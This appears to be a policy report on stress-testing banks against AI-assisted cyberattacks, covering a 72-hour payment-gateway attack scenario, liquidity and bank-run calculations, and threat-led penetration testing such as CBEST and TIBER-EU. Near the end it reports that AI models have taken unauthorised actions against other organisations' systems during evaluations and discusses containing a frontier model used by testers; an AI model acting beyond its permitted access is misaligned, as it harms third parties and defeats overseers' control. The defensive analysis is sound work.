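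The vendor releases the patch at 18:00 on a Thursday, and the attack begins 12 hours later, on a Friday when many employers pay wages. Overnight, four banks block the gateway, which stops their payments but keeps attackers out. Attackers get into Banks A to D, four of the eight still exposed.

| Hour | What happens | Decision to take |
|---|---|---|
| −12 (Thu 18:00) | The vendor releases a patch for a severe flaw in the gateway | Install it untested, block the gateway or wait until morning |
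| 0 (Fri 06:00) | Bank A finds altered payee details in its wage payments | Whether to stop all outgoing payments |
| 1 | Banks B and C lose their payment systems | Who tells the supervisor, and who may convene the sector's crisis group |
| 2 | Bank D also finds altered payees | Whether the supervisor warns other banks about the gateway before anyone confirms the cause |
| 3 | Two large banks refuse payments from A to D | What proof they will require before reconnecting |
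| 4 | The four exposed banks that attackers have not entered learn of the danger | Whether to shut down on payday |
| 6 (noon) | Customers complain about missing wages | What to tell the public, and who gets an emergency overdraft |
| 8 | Other payment routes have room for a fifth of the delayed payments | Which payments go first |
| 10 | An AI developer suspends the model that B and C use to examine their systems, fearing that the attackers use it too | Which systems staff examine by hand |
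| 12 (18:00) | The payment day is due to end | Whether to extend it |
| 15 | A false rumour spreads that Bank H, which is healthy, has run out of money | Who denies it, and with what evidence |
| 20 (Sat 02:00) | Bank A's backup loads, but disagrees with the payment system's records | Which record to trust |
| 26 | The vendor withdraws the patch because it stops some older systems | Whether banks that installed it should remove it |
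| 30 (noon) | Cash machines run short in several towns | Where to send cash first |
| 36 | A to D ask the same specialist firm to certify their systems, and it can take two | Who sets the order |
| 44 (Sun 02:00) | Attackers return to Bank C, which restored its systems with the flaw still open | Whether other restored banks go offline again |
| 50 | The vendor releases a working patch | Whether to shorten the usual tests |
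| 56 (14:00) | Banks A and B ask to reconnect | Whether the others accept their proof |
| 62 | Authorities prepare a public statement | Whether to promise that every bank will open on Monday |
| 68 (Mon 02:00) | Friday's unpaid wages wait alongside Monday's payments | Which to process first |
| 72 (06:00) | The payment systems open | Which banks take part, and with what limits |

The events are a default, and the people running the exercise should change any that participants' decisions make impossible. If Bank C keeps its systems offline until Sunday's patch, the attackers can't return at hour 44. If the supervisor warns the other banks at hour 1, one of them may have time to block the gateway and avoid the attack.

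Hour 12 is the first formal deadline under the Bank of England's impact tolerance for payments. Bank A might be right to miss it, since meeting it could mean sending wages to the wrong people. The supervisor therefore needs to record both that a bank missed the deadline and why.

A Friday start gives technicians a weekend to make repairs before the payment systems reopen, but customers have to get through that weekend without their wages. If the same attack began on a Monday, three payment days would end within the 72 hours, at hours 12, 36 and 60. A supervisor can therefore make the test more severe by changing only when the attack starts.

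The suspension of the AI model at hour 10 is the event most open to challenge, because no developer has yet withdrawn a model during an attack on banks. A supervisor short of time could leave this event out with little loss, unless the map shows that several banks depend on the same model.

### The same attack with more and less warning

Running the scenario with three warning times shows how much of the damage depends on speed. With no warning, attackers use the flaw before the vendor knows about it, and the patch arrives a week after the first attack.

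| | 14 days | 12 hours | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that have patched when the attack begins | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Banks that have blocked the gateway | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Banks still exposed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Banks that attackers get into | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Banks with payments stopped at first | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Banks with payments stopped if every exposed bank shuts down | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| First working patch | Before the attack | Hour 50 | Day 7 |

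Twelve hours of warning reduces the number of banks that attackers get into from six to four. At first, though, more banks stop making payments than with no warning, because four others have closed the gateway themselves. Those four still have clean records and can reopen once they have a working patch, while a bank that attackers have entered must investigate and rebuild. A supervisor who counted only closed banks would therefore wrongly conclude that the warning had done harm.

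With 14 days of warning, only two banks are in serious trouble, and the other 18 can help them. The supervisor then focuses on the fortnight before the attack and why the two banks had not finished patching. Each bank can supply the dates on which it finished installing its last ten critical patches, and the supervisor can use those instead of the scenario's assumed 21 days.

Without advance warning, banks and authorities face different decisions on the same timetable. At hour 2 the supervisor can see that several banks are in trouble but has no published flaw to connect them, so a warning about the gateway would be a guess. No patch arrives on Sunday, so by Monday morning banks must decide whether to reopen with a flaw that everyone now knows about, and authorities must decide whether to let them. Any bank without another way to protect the gateway has to stay closed, however good its backups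 are.

No direct evidence supports the assumption that attackers get into half of the exposed banks. The results would be one, two and three banks if they got into a quarter, and four, eight and 12 if they got into all of them. The no-warning attack reaches three times as many banks as the 14-day one in each case, so the comparison between runs is more reliable than any single number.

### Setting severity without a loss history

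Supervisors can base a recession scenario on how far house prices fell in past crises, but no financial system has been through a simultaneous, AI-assisted attack on many of its banks. They therefore have no basis for calling such an attack scenario a one-in-100-year event.

Some parts of a scenario have precedents, such as the T2 outage, the repairs after CrowdStrike and the attacks that Google recorded in 2025. Scenario writers can take each setting from an event or a test and record the source, so that participants who disagree have something specific to dispute.

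A scenario can be severe in many respects and still depend on only one or two unlikely assumptions, because the eight choices are seldom independent. An attacker who uses a flaw unknown to the vendor also gets a victim with no warning and no patch. A vendor who must write a patch in a hurry is more likely to release a bad one, and a state that wants panic will spread rumours on the day it attacks. If the choices were independent, and each were set at a value that occurs in one attack in ten, all eight would occur together in only one attack in 100 million, and participants would be right to dismiss the scenario.

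Adding unrelated events to a scenario can make its results harder to interpret. Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* describes a three-day exercise, organised by the US securities industry's trade body, in which more than 1,000 participants faced a deliberately compounded crisis that included a category 5 hurricane. This is good practice at making decisions with incomplete information. It would be a weaker basis for judging banks' readiness for frontier AI, because an attacker can't cause a hurricane and a bank that failed could attribute its failure to the storm.

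### The charge that such scenarios are implausible

Bankers can reasonably object to a scenario like the one above. Most major incidents in the EU in 2025 did not affect other institutions, and the PHP flaws of October 2026 led to no reported mass exploitation in their first five days. Preparing for 12 simultaneous failures takes money and staff away from dealing with stolen passwords and old servers, which cause trouble every week. Participants also give less thought to a scenario they don't believe, so the supervisor can learn less from an exaggerated test than from a moderate one.

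GARP, an association of risk managers, uses the CrowdStrike outage to argue that firms should prepare for severe yet plausible scenarios that they may once have thought unlikely or beyond their control. But the outage was an accident, so it is much stronger evidence for assuming that an attack would hit many firms at once than for assuming that it would corrupt data or be followed by a second attack.

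Reverse stress testing handles disagreement about which attacks are plausible better than ordinary stress testing does. The supervisor chooses a failure and works back to the mildest attack that would cause it, instead of choosing an attack and testing what would fail. Participants don't have to agree on what is plausible beforehand, because they can judge how far the resulting attack is from past incidents.

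Suppose the 20 banks and their suppliers could rebuild three banks over the weekend but not four. If no bank blocks the gateway, and the warning is no longer than the time the banks take to finish patching, the number that attackers get into is

*banks entered = 12 × ½ × (1 − warning time ÷ patching time)*

The result is three when the warning is half the patching time. For that result, banks that take 21 days to patch would need ten and a half days' warning. With 12 hours' warning, they would have to finish patching within a day.

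Blocking the gateway is another way to stay within the limit. If six of the 12 banks blocked it in time, instead of four, attackers would get into three of the remaining six. But nine banks would then have stopped payments, so this helps only if the sector can manage without them for a while. With no warning at all, neither faster patching nor blocking would help. The sector would need to be able to rebuild six banks, halve the attackers' success rate through better detection and containment, or have only six banks using the gateway.

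The sector in the example fails if attackers exploit a flaw within ten days of the patch, unless enough banks block the gateway. Attackers already move that fast, so a banker who calls the scenario far-fetched has to dispute a more specific assumption, such as the success rate or the number of banks that can be rebuilt in a weekend. The banker would have a much stronger case if the sector failed only after attackers corrupted the data of all 20 banks on the same day.

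Reverse testing lets a bank that wants to look strong choose an implausible cause for its failure. If asked what would stop its payments for three days, it might describe the simultaneous loss of four data centres. The supervisor can limit this by specifying the failure, asking each bank for the mildest event that would cause it, and comparing the answers. If 11 banks name the gateway and one names an earthquake, that bank has probably not searched thoroughly for milder causes.

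### How quickly a scenario goes out of date

The narratives in the ESRB's note assume that European institutions lack authorised access to frontier models or to anything comparable with what attackers have. The note was published on 7 July 2026, with a data cut-off of 1 June. Between those dates, Anthropic released Fable 5, and the US restricted access and then restored it. The assumption is still useful for a scenario, but it had become hypothetical by the time the note was published.

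The Bank of England noted in its July report that AI models had progressed faster than many experts expected. If the Bank's 2027 test takes as long as CORST26, a scenario launched in spring 2027 would produce findings in summer 2028, and by then a warning time fixed at launch would be more than a year old.

A supervisor can write most of a scenario early and test it with firms, because questions such as who may shut down a payment service, which record of payees to trust and what proof a bank needs before reconnecting will be much the same in 2028. The warning time, the number of banks that attackers can enter at once and the availability of defensive AI change quickly, so the supervisor can leave these blank until a few weeks before the exercise. The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which the Bank started in July, is a natural source of current values because, according to Business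 Quarter, it brings together firms with access to advanced models, regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC.

Late changes make it harder to compare one year with the next. If four banks fail in 2027 and six in 2029, the banks may have become weaker or the scenario harsher. Running an unchanged version alongside the updated one would separate these two effects. The 14-day version suits this purpose because it depends least on what the newest models can do and most on how quickly banks patch.

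## Estimating the effect on payments, liquidity and confidence

A scenario sets out which banks stop paying and for how long. The supervisor then has to estimate who runs short of money as a result, and whether a failure that technicians could repair in three days causes a financial crisis before then. This means tracing the missing payments to the banks and customers that were counting on them.

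### Three channels

In CST24, the Bank of England looked at how a disruption could threaten financial stability through operational, financial and confidence channels. In the operational channel, one firm can't operate because another firm's systems are down. In the financial channel, a firm's systems work but the money it expected has not arrived, so it has to borrow, sell assets or delay its own payments. In the confidence channel, people act on fear, for example by withdrawing money from a bank that has not been attacked.

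Customers can lose confidence in a bank even if all its computers work. In June 2014, depositors ran on FIB, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, after phishing emails spread the claim that it was short of cash. Duffie and Younger (2019) note in *Cyber Runs* that another bank's failure had already made people nervous. The Bank of England (2024) says more generally that an operational disruption can start a financial shock or amplify one already under way.

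Mackinnon and Benjamin's letter on CST24's findings has annexes for tracing how an incident could become a crisis. They contain planning tools, examples of measures that could limit the damage, and the barriers to those measures. The table below applies this approach to a bank that can't send payments. The last column draws on CST24's findings. One of these, reported by Wiles in *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, is that some firms had not tested all their workarounds.

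| Channel | What happens | What to estimate | What could stop it | Barrier found in CST24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Payments queue inside the bank | Value of late payments, hour by hour | Another payment route | Untested workarounds |
| Financial | Recipients lack cash for their own payments | Each recipient's shortfall | Loans to recipients | Banks know too little about customers' funding |
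| Confidence | Customers and lenders avoid banks they suspect | Withdrawals per day | Fast, consistent information | Customer-facing staff may not know the crisis procedures |

If the payments go out by another route before the end of the day, the supervisor can often stop at the first row. If they don't, the supervisor then calculates who is short and by how much.

### The payment-shortfall calculation

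Banks pay one another from their reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. For each bank, the calculation is

*shortfall = obligations due − opening reserves − payments received*

A negative result means the bank has money to spare. Suppose Bank B starts the day with €15 million, expects €40 million from Bank A and owes €50 million to Bank C. On a normal day it has €5 million left over. If an attack stops A from paying, B is 50 − 15 − 0 = €35 million short.

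Suppose C starts with €20 million and owes €45 million to others. The effect on C depends on what B does with its remaining €15 million.

| | Normal day | A can't pay, B pays what it can | A can't pay, B keeps its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's position | €5m to spare | €35m short | €35m short |
| C receives from B | €50m | €15m | Nothing |
| C's position | €25m to spare | €10m short | €25m short |

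The shortfalls in the middle column total €45 million, but the two banks need only €35 million between them. Lending that amount to B would let it pay C in full, which would eliminate C's shortfall. A supervisor who adds up every bank's shortfall will therefore overstate the amount the central bank has to lend.

The missing €40 million is still in A's account. If A recovers overnight and pays, B can repay its loan the next day. If A stays down, and B expects another €40 million from A and owes another €40 million to others, B's borrowing rises from €35 million to €75 million.

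Liquidity needs also depend on when payments are made during the day. If B has to pay C at 10:00 and A normally pays at 15:00, B needs €35 million for five hours even on a normal day. An end-of-day calculation would not show this, so the supervisor should calculate liquidity needs by the hour for the largest payments.

### A simulated attack on the US payment network

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) did a similar calculation in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, using 2018 data on real payments from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and five banks sent close to half of it.

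In the study's scenario, an attack stops one of these five banks from sending payments for a whole day. The bank still receives payments, because Fedwire credits its account whether or not its computers work, and every other bank pays as usual. The attacked bank therefore accumulates money that other banks need. Another bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. Impairment in this sense is a sign of strain and doesn't mean that the bank has failed to pay anyone.

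In the working paper, only 6% of banks became impaired on average, but they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average at 31% of the network. Supervisors should use the published figure. The working paper's other estimates, which follow, may also be somewhat high.

An attacker who chose days publicly known to be busy would increase the impact by about 11%. One who also knew when the target bank had its largest payments would increase it by about 25%, and one with full knowledge of the network by about 63%. A spy inside a bank could therefore make a later attack considerably worse.

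Eisenbach and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of minor banks whose failure to pay would impair one of the top five. Among US banks with less than $10 billion in assets, they found such a group on 23 of 250 days, and it contained 24 banks on average. When they added US branches of foreign banks of the same size, they found one on 180 days, and on half of those days two institutions or fewer were enough. An attacker would have to know which institutions to choose, but the finding is still a good reason for a supervisor to select participants by the payments they send as well as by their assets.

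If the attack lasted five days, the share of assets at impaired banks would rise from just over 30% to almost 60%, and the money needed to bring all impaired banks back to the threshold would grow from $122 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate assumes other banks keep paying the attacked bank all week, which few would do. But it also leaves out withdrawals by depositors and lenders, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

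### When banks hold on to their money

The study's main scenario assumes that banks do not react. In a second version, a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they did at any moment in 2018. Other banks then don't receive that bank's payments either, and some of them also stop paying.

This hoarding made the impact on banks' reserves only about 1% larger, because a bank that stops paying protects its own balance. But the payments that banks did not make were worth more than 2.5 times a day's US GDP, or about 0.75 times excluding the attacked bank. A supervisor who measured only banks' reserves would conclude that hoarding hardly matters and miss the harm to the companies waiting for those payments.

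On a normal day, banks send one another about 30 times a day's GDP, so the comparison with GDP sounds more alarming than it should. The unmade payments came to between 5% and 35% of the usual daily value. Most were transfers between financial institutions rather than payments for customers. These transfers are large and relatively few, so banks could handle some of them by hand.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' buildings and communications in New York, banks that were unsure what they would receive hoarded money as a precaution, according to research cited by Duffie and Younger. This was reasonable, because a bank in B's position that pays C €15 million may need the money an hour later, but it leaves the next bank short.

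Payment systems that reduce how much money banks have to move in normal times can make a disruption worse. CHIPS, a private US system, offsets payments against one another. If one bank owes another $40 million and is owed $38 million, only $2 million has to move. If CHIPS failed and banks sent the full amounts through Fedwire instead, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the extra payments would average about three times the banks' reserves. Banks can use the same reserves several times in a day, but many would still run short. If a bank says it would reroute payments, its supervisor should therefore ask how much more money the other route requires.

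### Runs on banks that still work

Duffie and Younger studied what would happen if an attack led large depositors, such as companies and investment funds, to withdraw their money from big banks. These depositors need the money for daily payments, so they would leave for fear of losing access to it, even if they did not doubt that the bank was solvent.

The study covers 12 large US banks that held more than $2.8 trillion of such deposits in 2018. It compares three 30-day runs on a typical large bank: one in which about 24% of the deposits leave, as existing liquidity rules imply, an adverse cyber run of 50%, and a severe one of 75%. The bank could cover the first two from its own liquid assets. In the severe run it would have moderate shortfalls, which it could probably meet by borrowing against its government bonds or from the Federal Reserve.

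Banks differ in how quickly they can raise cash, which the reassuring average does not show. Liquid assets covered about 78% of the 12 banks' large deposits, and reserves, the only part a bank can use immediately, covered about 25%. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, institutional investors pulled more than 10% a day out of some money market funds at the peak. At 10% a day, the banks' reserves would last about two and a half days, after which the banks would depend on selling bonds or borrowing against them. Custody banks, which hold securities on behalf of investors, had liquid assets covering only about 50% of their large deposits, so a severe run would exceed their liquid assets.

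The result is also weak evidence about small banks, which are the ones that lose deposits in the ESRB's narrative about gradual loss of trust. A supervisor would need to repeat the calculation with small banks' figures, including their retail deposits. US rules assume that only 3% of stable retail deposits leave in a 30-day crisis, which might be far too low if customers saw that their neighbours' bank had stopped working.

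An outage can also delay a run. Customers can't withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down, so being first in the queue brings no advantage. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that customers may instead withdraw from parts of the same bank that still work. The attacked bank could be in the most danger when it reopens and customers can withdraw again, which a scenario that ends when service resumes would miss.

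A run can disrupt payments even if every bank survives. Depositors would probably move their money into government money market funds, which hold safe assets but are not connected to the payment system. A company that moved all its cash into these funds could struggle to pay its staff, even though the cash was safe.

### Newer models

Some recent research extends beyond banks. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik, 2026) simulates outages in the US repo market, where firms borrow cash, often overnight, by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back. It uses transaction records and estimates the chance and length of outages from a commercial firm's ratings of each institution's cyber security.

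An outage at one lender affected seven borrowers on average. The worst outage affected more than 20 borrowers, disrupted over $100 billion of funding and raised repo rates by more than half a percentage point. The extra interest on $100 billion would be only about $1.4 million a night. The greater danger is that a borrower fails to find a new lender before its payments are due, because firms in this market trade with a small, stable group of partners.

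The ratings suggested that banks and securities dealers were the most likely to suffer an outage. But outages at asset managers, mainly money market funds, did the most harm because these firms supply most of the cash. A bank supervisor who includes only banks in a test would therefore miss the most important lenders. Outages at 9:00 and 14:00 had the largest immediate effects, though outages starting between 7:00 and 8:00 could be worse if the institution recovered slowly.

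Shared technology makes these effects larger. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential customer lists to simulate an attack on a company that provides data services to several large and medium-sized US banks. On average, the attack impaired banks holding 60% of assets, compared with 38% for an attack on one of the five largest banks.

*Cybersecurity and financial stability* uses a theoretical model to examine how banks that share IT systems should divide the work of protecting them. If an attacker can reach every bank through the least protected one, authorities should concentrate on that bank. They should instead support the most capable bank if it can protect the rest, for instance by finding a flaw before attackers do. Frontier AI could strengthen the case for both approaches, because it makes it easier for attackers to search many banks for the weakest and for a strong bank to search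 shared software for flaws.

None of these studies includes AI as a separate factor. A supervisor can add it by changing the studies' inputs, especially the number of institutions that fail together and the length of the outage. The probabilities need more care, because security ratings that reflect how institutions coped with slower attackers may understate the current likelihood of an outage.

### Why corrupted data can be worse than an outage

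When a bank's system goes down with its records intact, the bank still knows what it owes and can send the waiting payments once the system returns, so the main harm is delay. If an attacker has altered the records, as in CST22, the bank can't trust the system even though it still runs.

Suppose A's records have been altered, and A sends the €40 million meant for B to another bank. B is €35 million short, as in the outage. But A also has to get the money back from a recipient who may have spent it, and large payments on systems such as Fedwire are final. If A pays B as well, it is €40 million out of pocket until it recovers the first payment. If it refuses, B has a claim on A that may take lawyers months to settle.

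The damage also grows until someone notices, because a bank with wrong payee details can misdirect thousands more payments in an hour. Other banks can't be sure whether their own records are affected, so they have a further reason to hold on to their money. An outage can still do more harm than altered records if the attacker has changed only a few accounts and the bank can isolate them quickly, so a supervisor should estimate how many payments are in doubt before deciding which event is worse.

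### Disconnecting a suspect bank

Wiles reports that CST24 found firms' decisions about disconnecting from critical systems affect how well they can limit the damage to financial stability. In the example above, if B stays connected to A and is infected, it can't send C anything, and C is €25 million short instead of €10 million. If B disconnects and A repairs its payment system by noon, B stays €35 million short because it can't receive the money A is now ready to send.

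Disconnection also hurts A's customers and anyone else waiting for money from A. B's security staff may consider only the risk of infection, while its treasury staff consider only the missing money. Mackinnon and Benjamin therefore urge firms to make sure all their business functions understand the options, and to include the possible effects on financial stability in their plans.

They also suggest that firms check whether they could keep a reduced connection. For example, B might close its ordinary links to A but accept a few large payments that staff at both banks have confirmed by telephone. A small number of transfers accounts for much of the value moved between banks, so this could clear a large part of the shortfall, but it would do little for thousands of employees waiting for wages.

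A supervisor can estimate the benefit by doing the payment calculation twice, once with A fully disconnected and once with only its ten largest payments going through. If few banks run short in the second case, the firms have a strong reason to build and test that limited connection before they need it.

### What central bank lending can fix

A central bank can lend B the missing €35 million against good collateral. In 1985 a software failure left the Bank of New York unable to deliver large quantities of securities as agreed, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion. The loan gave the bank time to repair the software, and other institutions still received their money.

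The same tool might be large enough for a bigger attack. The $1 trillion that Eisenbach and colleagues estimated for the fifth day would have expanded the Federal Reserve's balance sheet by over 20%. However, that is the amount needed to bring banks back up to the study's impairment threshold, and banks could probably keep making payments with less.

Central bank lending works only if the money can reach those who need it. Banks need suitable collateral to borrow, and they may be reluctant to ask because borrowing from the central bank can make them look weak. Money market funds have no direct access to the Federal Reserve's intraday credit. Duffie and Younger add that US law prevents the Federal Reserve from giving emergency loans to a single securities dealer, although it can open a programme for many dealers in a wider crisis. If the central bank's payment system is down, as T2 was for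 about ten hours in February 2025, a loan may not reach anyone until the system restarts.

A loan can't repair A's records or show it which customers to pay. It also can't make B pass the money on if B expects a worse shortage tomorrow. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities may also have to suspend liquidity requirements, declare a bank holiday to allow time for repairs, or publicly identify important banks that the attack has not affected. Identifying unaffected banks could calm depositors quickly, but if an authority cleared a bank and then found an intruder there, it would have trouble persuading anyone the next time.

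Duffie and Younger propose a further backup, an emergency payment bank that authorities would activate only during a crisis to process payments between important nonbank financial firms. It would give these payments another route, which lending does not. It would have to run on separate technology, because a flaw it shared with the banks could make them all fail at the same time.

### Do cyber losses belong in capital stress tests?

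According to Baudino, authorities can bring cyber risk into stress testing by adding an attack to a financial stress test and estimating losses and liquidity shortages, or by testing separately whether firms can keep operating. The main argument for separate tests, which Wiles reports from CST24, is that capital absorbs losses but doesn't restore a service. If a bank could make up for a slow recovery by holding more capital, it might do that, and its customers would still be without their wages.

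A cyberattack can weaken a bank financially. According to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), extreme cyber losses could cause funding strains and raise doubts about solvency. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated that if the payments missing after a one-day attack never arrived, a bank at the 95th percentile of affected banks would lose the equivalent of 37% of its tier 1 capital, its highest-quality capital.

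That calculation makes the very harsh assumption that the whole shortfall is a permanent loss. Borrowing €35 million for two days at 5% a year would cost B less than €10,000. If just 1% of A's €40 million never arrived, B would lose €400,000, about 40 times as much. The effect on capital therefore depends almost entirely on the share of payments that nobody can recover, and there is little evidence about its size. A supervisor can test several values, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, to see at what point a bank's capital falls too low.

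In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) recommend that cyber exercises continue to test containment and recovery, but also simulate the effects on capital and liquidity. These effects include funding stress, demands for extra collateral, and fire sales, in which hurried selling lowers the value of other firms' assets. They also want central banks' contingency plans to cover emergency lending during a cyber incident, because AI could make disruptions, market reactions and liquidity problems unfold faster than authorities are used to.

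AI could speed up the market reaction even if it played no part in the attack. Adrian (2026) warns in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that synchronised trading strategies could make asset prices move together. If many funds' models respond to an outage by selling the same bonds, a bank that needs to sell those bonds to cover its payment shortfall will get less for them.

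The IMF staff's approach is the most useful for a supervisor, as long as the results stay separate. The operational test shows how many hours payments are down, the payment calculation shows which institutions need cash, and the capital calculation shows which could absorb the losses. In a combined score, a strong capital result could hide a weak recovery result.

The capital calculation should also use more than one starting capital ratio. A cyber loss worth 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets would reduce its capital ratio from 14% to 13% in a normal year. If a recession had already cut the ratio to 10%, the same loss would reduce it to 9%, and depositors would have more reason to worry. Testing a cyber loss during a recession is easy to justify because an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible can wait until banks are weak.

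## Running the test and judging the results

Every estimate of missing payments and emergency loans depends on how long the affected banks stay down, and the supervisor has to get that figure from the banks. A bank that reports ten hours may have timed a full rebuild last month, or it may have copied the number from its recovery plan. How the supervisor runs the test determines whether anyone can tell which.

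### Participants and notice

The dependency map is a better guide to whom to invite than a list of the largest banks. A payments test needs the banks that send the most, the payment system and a few small banks that rely on suppliers for almost everything. It also needs the suppliers, because more than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. The figure comes from YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026), a report on a speech by the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi.

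A cloud company that joins CORST as an observer or adviser doesn't have to reveal how many customers its engineers could help at night. The supervisor needs that number, so a supplier should take part as a player, with its real staffing. UK regulators can test the resilience of providers that the Treasury has designated as critical, but with other suppliers they may have to rely on goodwill or the banks' contracts.

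Firms also need to test together, because plans that work separately can conflict. The FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab* describes an exercise with the Ministry of Defence for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. The scenario combined false satellite navigation signals, damaged subsea cables and a cyberattack on a station where a cable comes ashore. Rathi said on 1 December that many of the plans firms had made alone failed once the simulated attack began. In its published findings, the FCA was milder, saying that firms might understand their own weaknesses but were less confident about spotting shared ones. Neither account gives recovery times, so the exercise is better evidence that firms should test together than of how badly they would perform.

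The supervisor also decides how much to tell participants beforehand. A bank needs weeks to free staff and prepare a safe place to rebuild a system, so an unannounced recovery test is impractical. But if the bank knows the exact hour, its best engineers will be waiting with the backup already loaded. One compromise is for the supervisor to agree a two-week window with the bank, then choose the hour and the backup copy itself. If the test starts at 02:00 on a Saturday, the result includes the time it takes to reach the engineers.

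### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The bank believes it can recover in time | Whether the belief is right | Supervisors, by comparing banks' answers |
| Document | The bank has a plan and has assigned people to it | Whether the plan works | Supervisors and the bank's internal auditors |
| Timed recovery | The bank rebuilt a particular system in a measured time | How long it would take if other banks needed the same help | An observer with a log of each step |
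| Live attack | Whether defences held and staff noticed | Whether the bank could rebuild afterwards | Accredited testers, with the regulator overseeing them |

A live attack is the most realistic of the four methods, but it is weak evidence about recovery because testers stop before they do damage. The supervisor therefore needs both a live attack and a timed recovery, and can use questionnaires and documents to decide where to look.

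The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which summarises 13 threat-led penetration tests, shows the weakness of self-assessment. Firms rated their own ability to collect and use intelligence about attackers, and the scores exceeded the targets in every area. In the same round, testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords and poorly tuned monitoring. The scores don't contradict the test results, because the two measured different things, but a supervisor who had seen only the scores would have had little reason to worry.

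A timed recovery can also mislead if the bank chooses when timing starts and stops. Customers are affected from the moment payments fail or are misdirected until the right people receive the right amounts. A bank that starts timing when its staff notice the attack and stops when the rebuilt system switches on leaves out the hours before detection and the time spent checking records afterwards. The supervisor should define the start and end points before the test.

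### Threat-led penetration tests

UK regulators have used CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes part when the regulators ask it to, when they agree to its request, or when an incident gives them reason to check its repairs. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA regularly agree on a list of firms to ask, so the interval between a firm's tests depends on the regulators' priorities.

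The firm first appoints a control group of a few senior people, the only staff who know about the test. If a supplier runs an important system, some of its people may have to join the group. The firm then hires two accredited providers. One works out which attackers could reasonably be expected to target the firm and writes scenarios, and the other carries these out on the live systems. The test relies on everyone else at the firm responding as they would to a real intruder, so the control group must tell the regulator immediately if word of the test gets out. Afterwards the testers assess how well the firm detected and responded to them, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

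The testers may have a commercial reason to be gentle because the firm hires them. The regulators limit this by overseeing the whole test and normally receiving the reports unredacted. They also encourage firms to use different testers each time, and will ask those that don't to explain why.

In 2024 the regulators introduced STAR-FS, a companion to CBEST for a wider range of firms. Supervisors have less to examine under STAR-FS, because they receive only the repair plan and summaries of the scope, the intelligence report and the test report, according to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Regulator Summary* (2024). The detection and response assessment is a minimum requirement in CBEST but optional in STAR-FS, according to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024). A supervisor who wants to know how quickly smaller banks notice an intruder should ask them to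 include it.

In the EU, the ECB and national central banks published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common method for threat-led penetration tests. DORA has since made these tests compulsory for institutions that the authorities select. These institutions must run one on live systems at least every three years, although an authority can change the interval. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and significant banks must use external testers. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA, so institutions can follow it to meet the legal requirement. DORA also allows pooled tests, in which several institutions test a provider they share. These are the most valuable kind for a supervisor worried about concentration risk, because one test covers a dependency common to all the institutions.

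### Revising the tests for attackers with AI

Three years is a long time between tests at the current pace of AI development. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. Nobody can project the trend that far with confidence, but even the older doubling time of eight months gives a factor of more than 20. A bank's good result in early 2026 may therefore be poor evidence of how well it would withstand an attack in 2028, even if the bank has changed nothing.

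Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities. In July, UK Finance (2026) said the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS, with an emphasis on disruption at several firms at once and less time to respond. Neither explains how the tests themselves will change.

Speed is the easier of these to add. A 12-week attack imitates a patient intruder, and a bank that notices the testers on the ninth day is faster than the median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations. But the ninth day would be far too late against GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run through AISI's hardest simulated network took just over five hours. If testers record how long each stage took, the supervisor can ask whether staff would still have noticed in time if the attackers had moved ten times faster.

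Giving the testers a frontier model would make the attack more realistic but riskier for a bank that is serving customers. AI models have already taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during evaluations, so the control group would need limits that the model can't change and a reliable way to stop it. A cautious supervisor could use the model on an isolated copy of the bank's network to measure how fast an attack could go, and use human testers on the live network to see whether the bank notices them.

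Simultaneous attacks are much harder to test, because attacking ten banks' live systems in the same week could cause the crisis the supervisor wants to prevent. The supervisor can instead use results from separate tests to improve the scenario. The earlier 72-hour scenario assumed, without direct evidence, that attackers get into half of the exposed banks. If testers reached the payment systems of six out of ten banks before anyone stopped them, the supervisor could replace that assumption with 60%. But ten banks is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%.

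### The payments tolerance as a pass mark

The Bank of England doesn't publish grades for firms in its cyber stress tests. The nearest thing to a pass mark is the Financial Policy Committee's impact tolerance for payments and settlement, under which payments should arrive by the end of the day they are due. How long a bank has to meet this depends on when the disruption begins. If the payment day ends at 18:00, an attack at 08:00 leaves ten hours and one at 16:00 leaves two. A supervisor who wants comparable results has to give every participant the same starting time.

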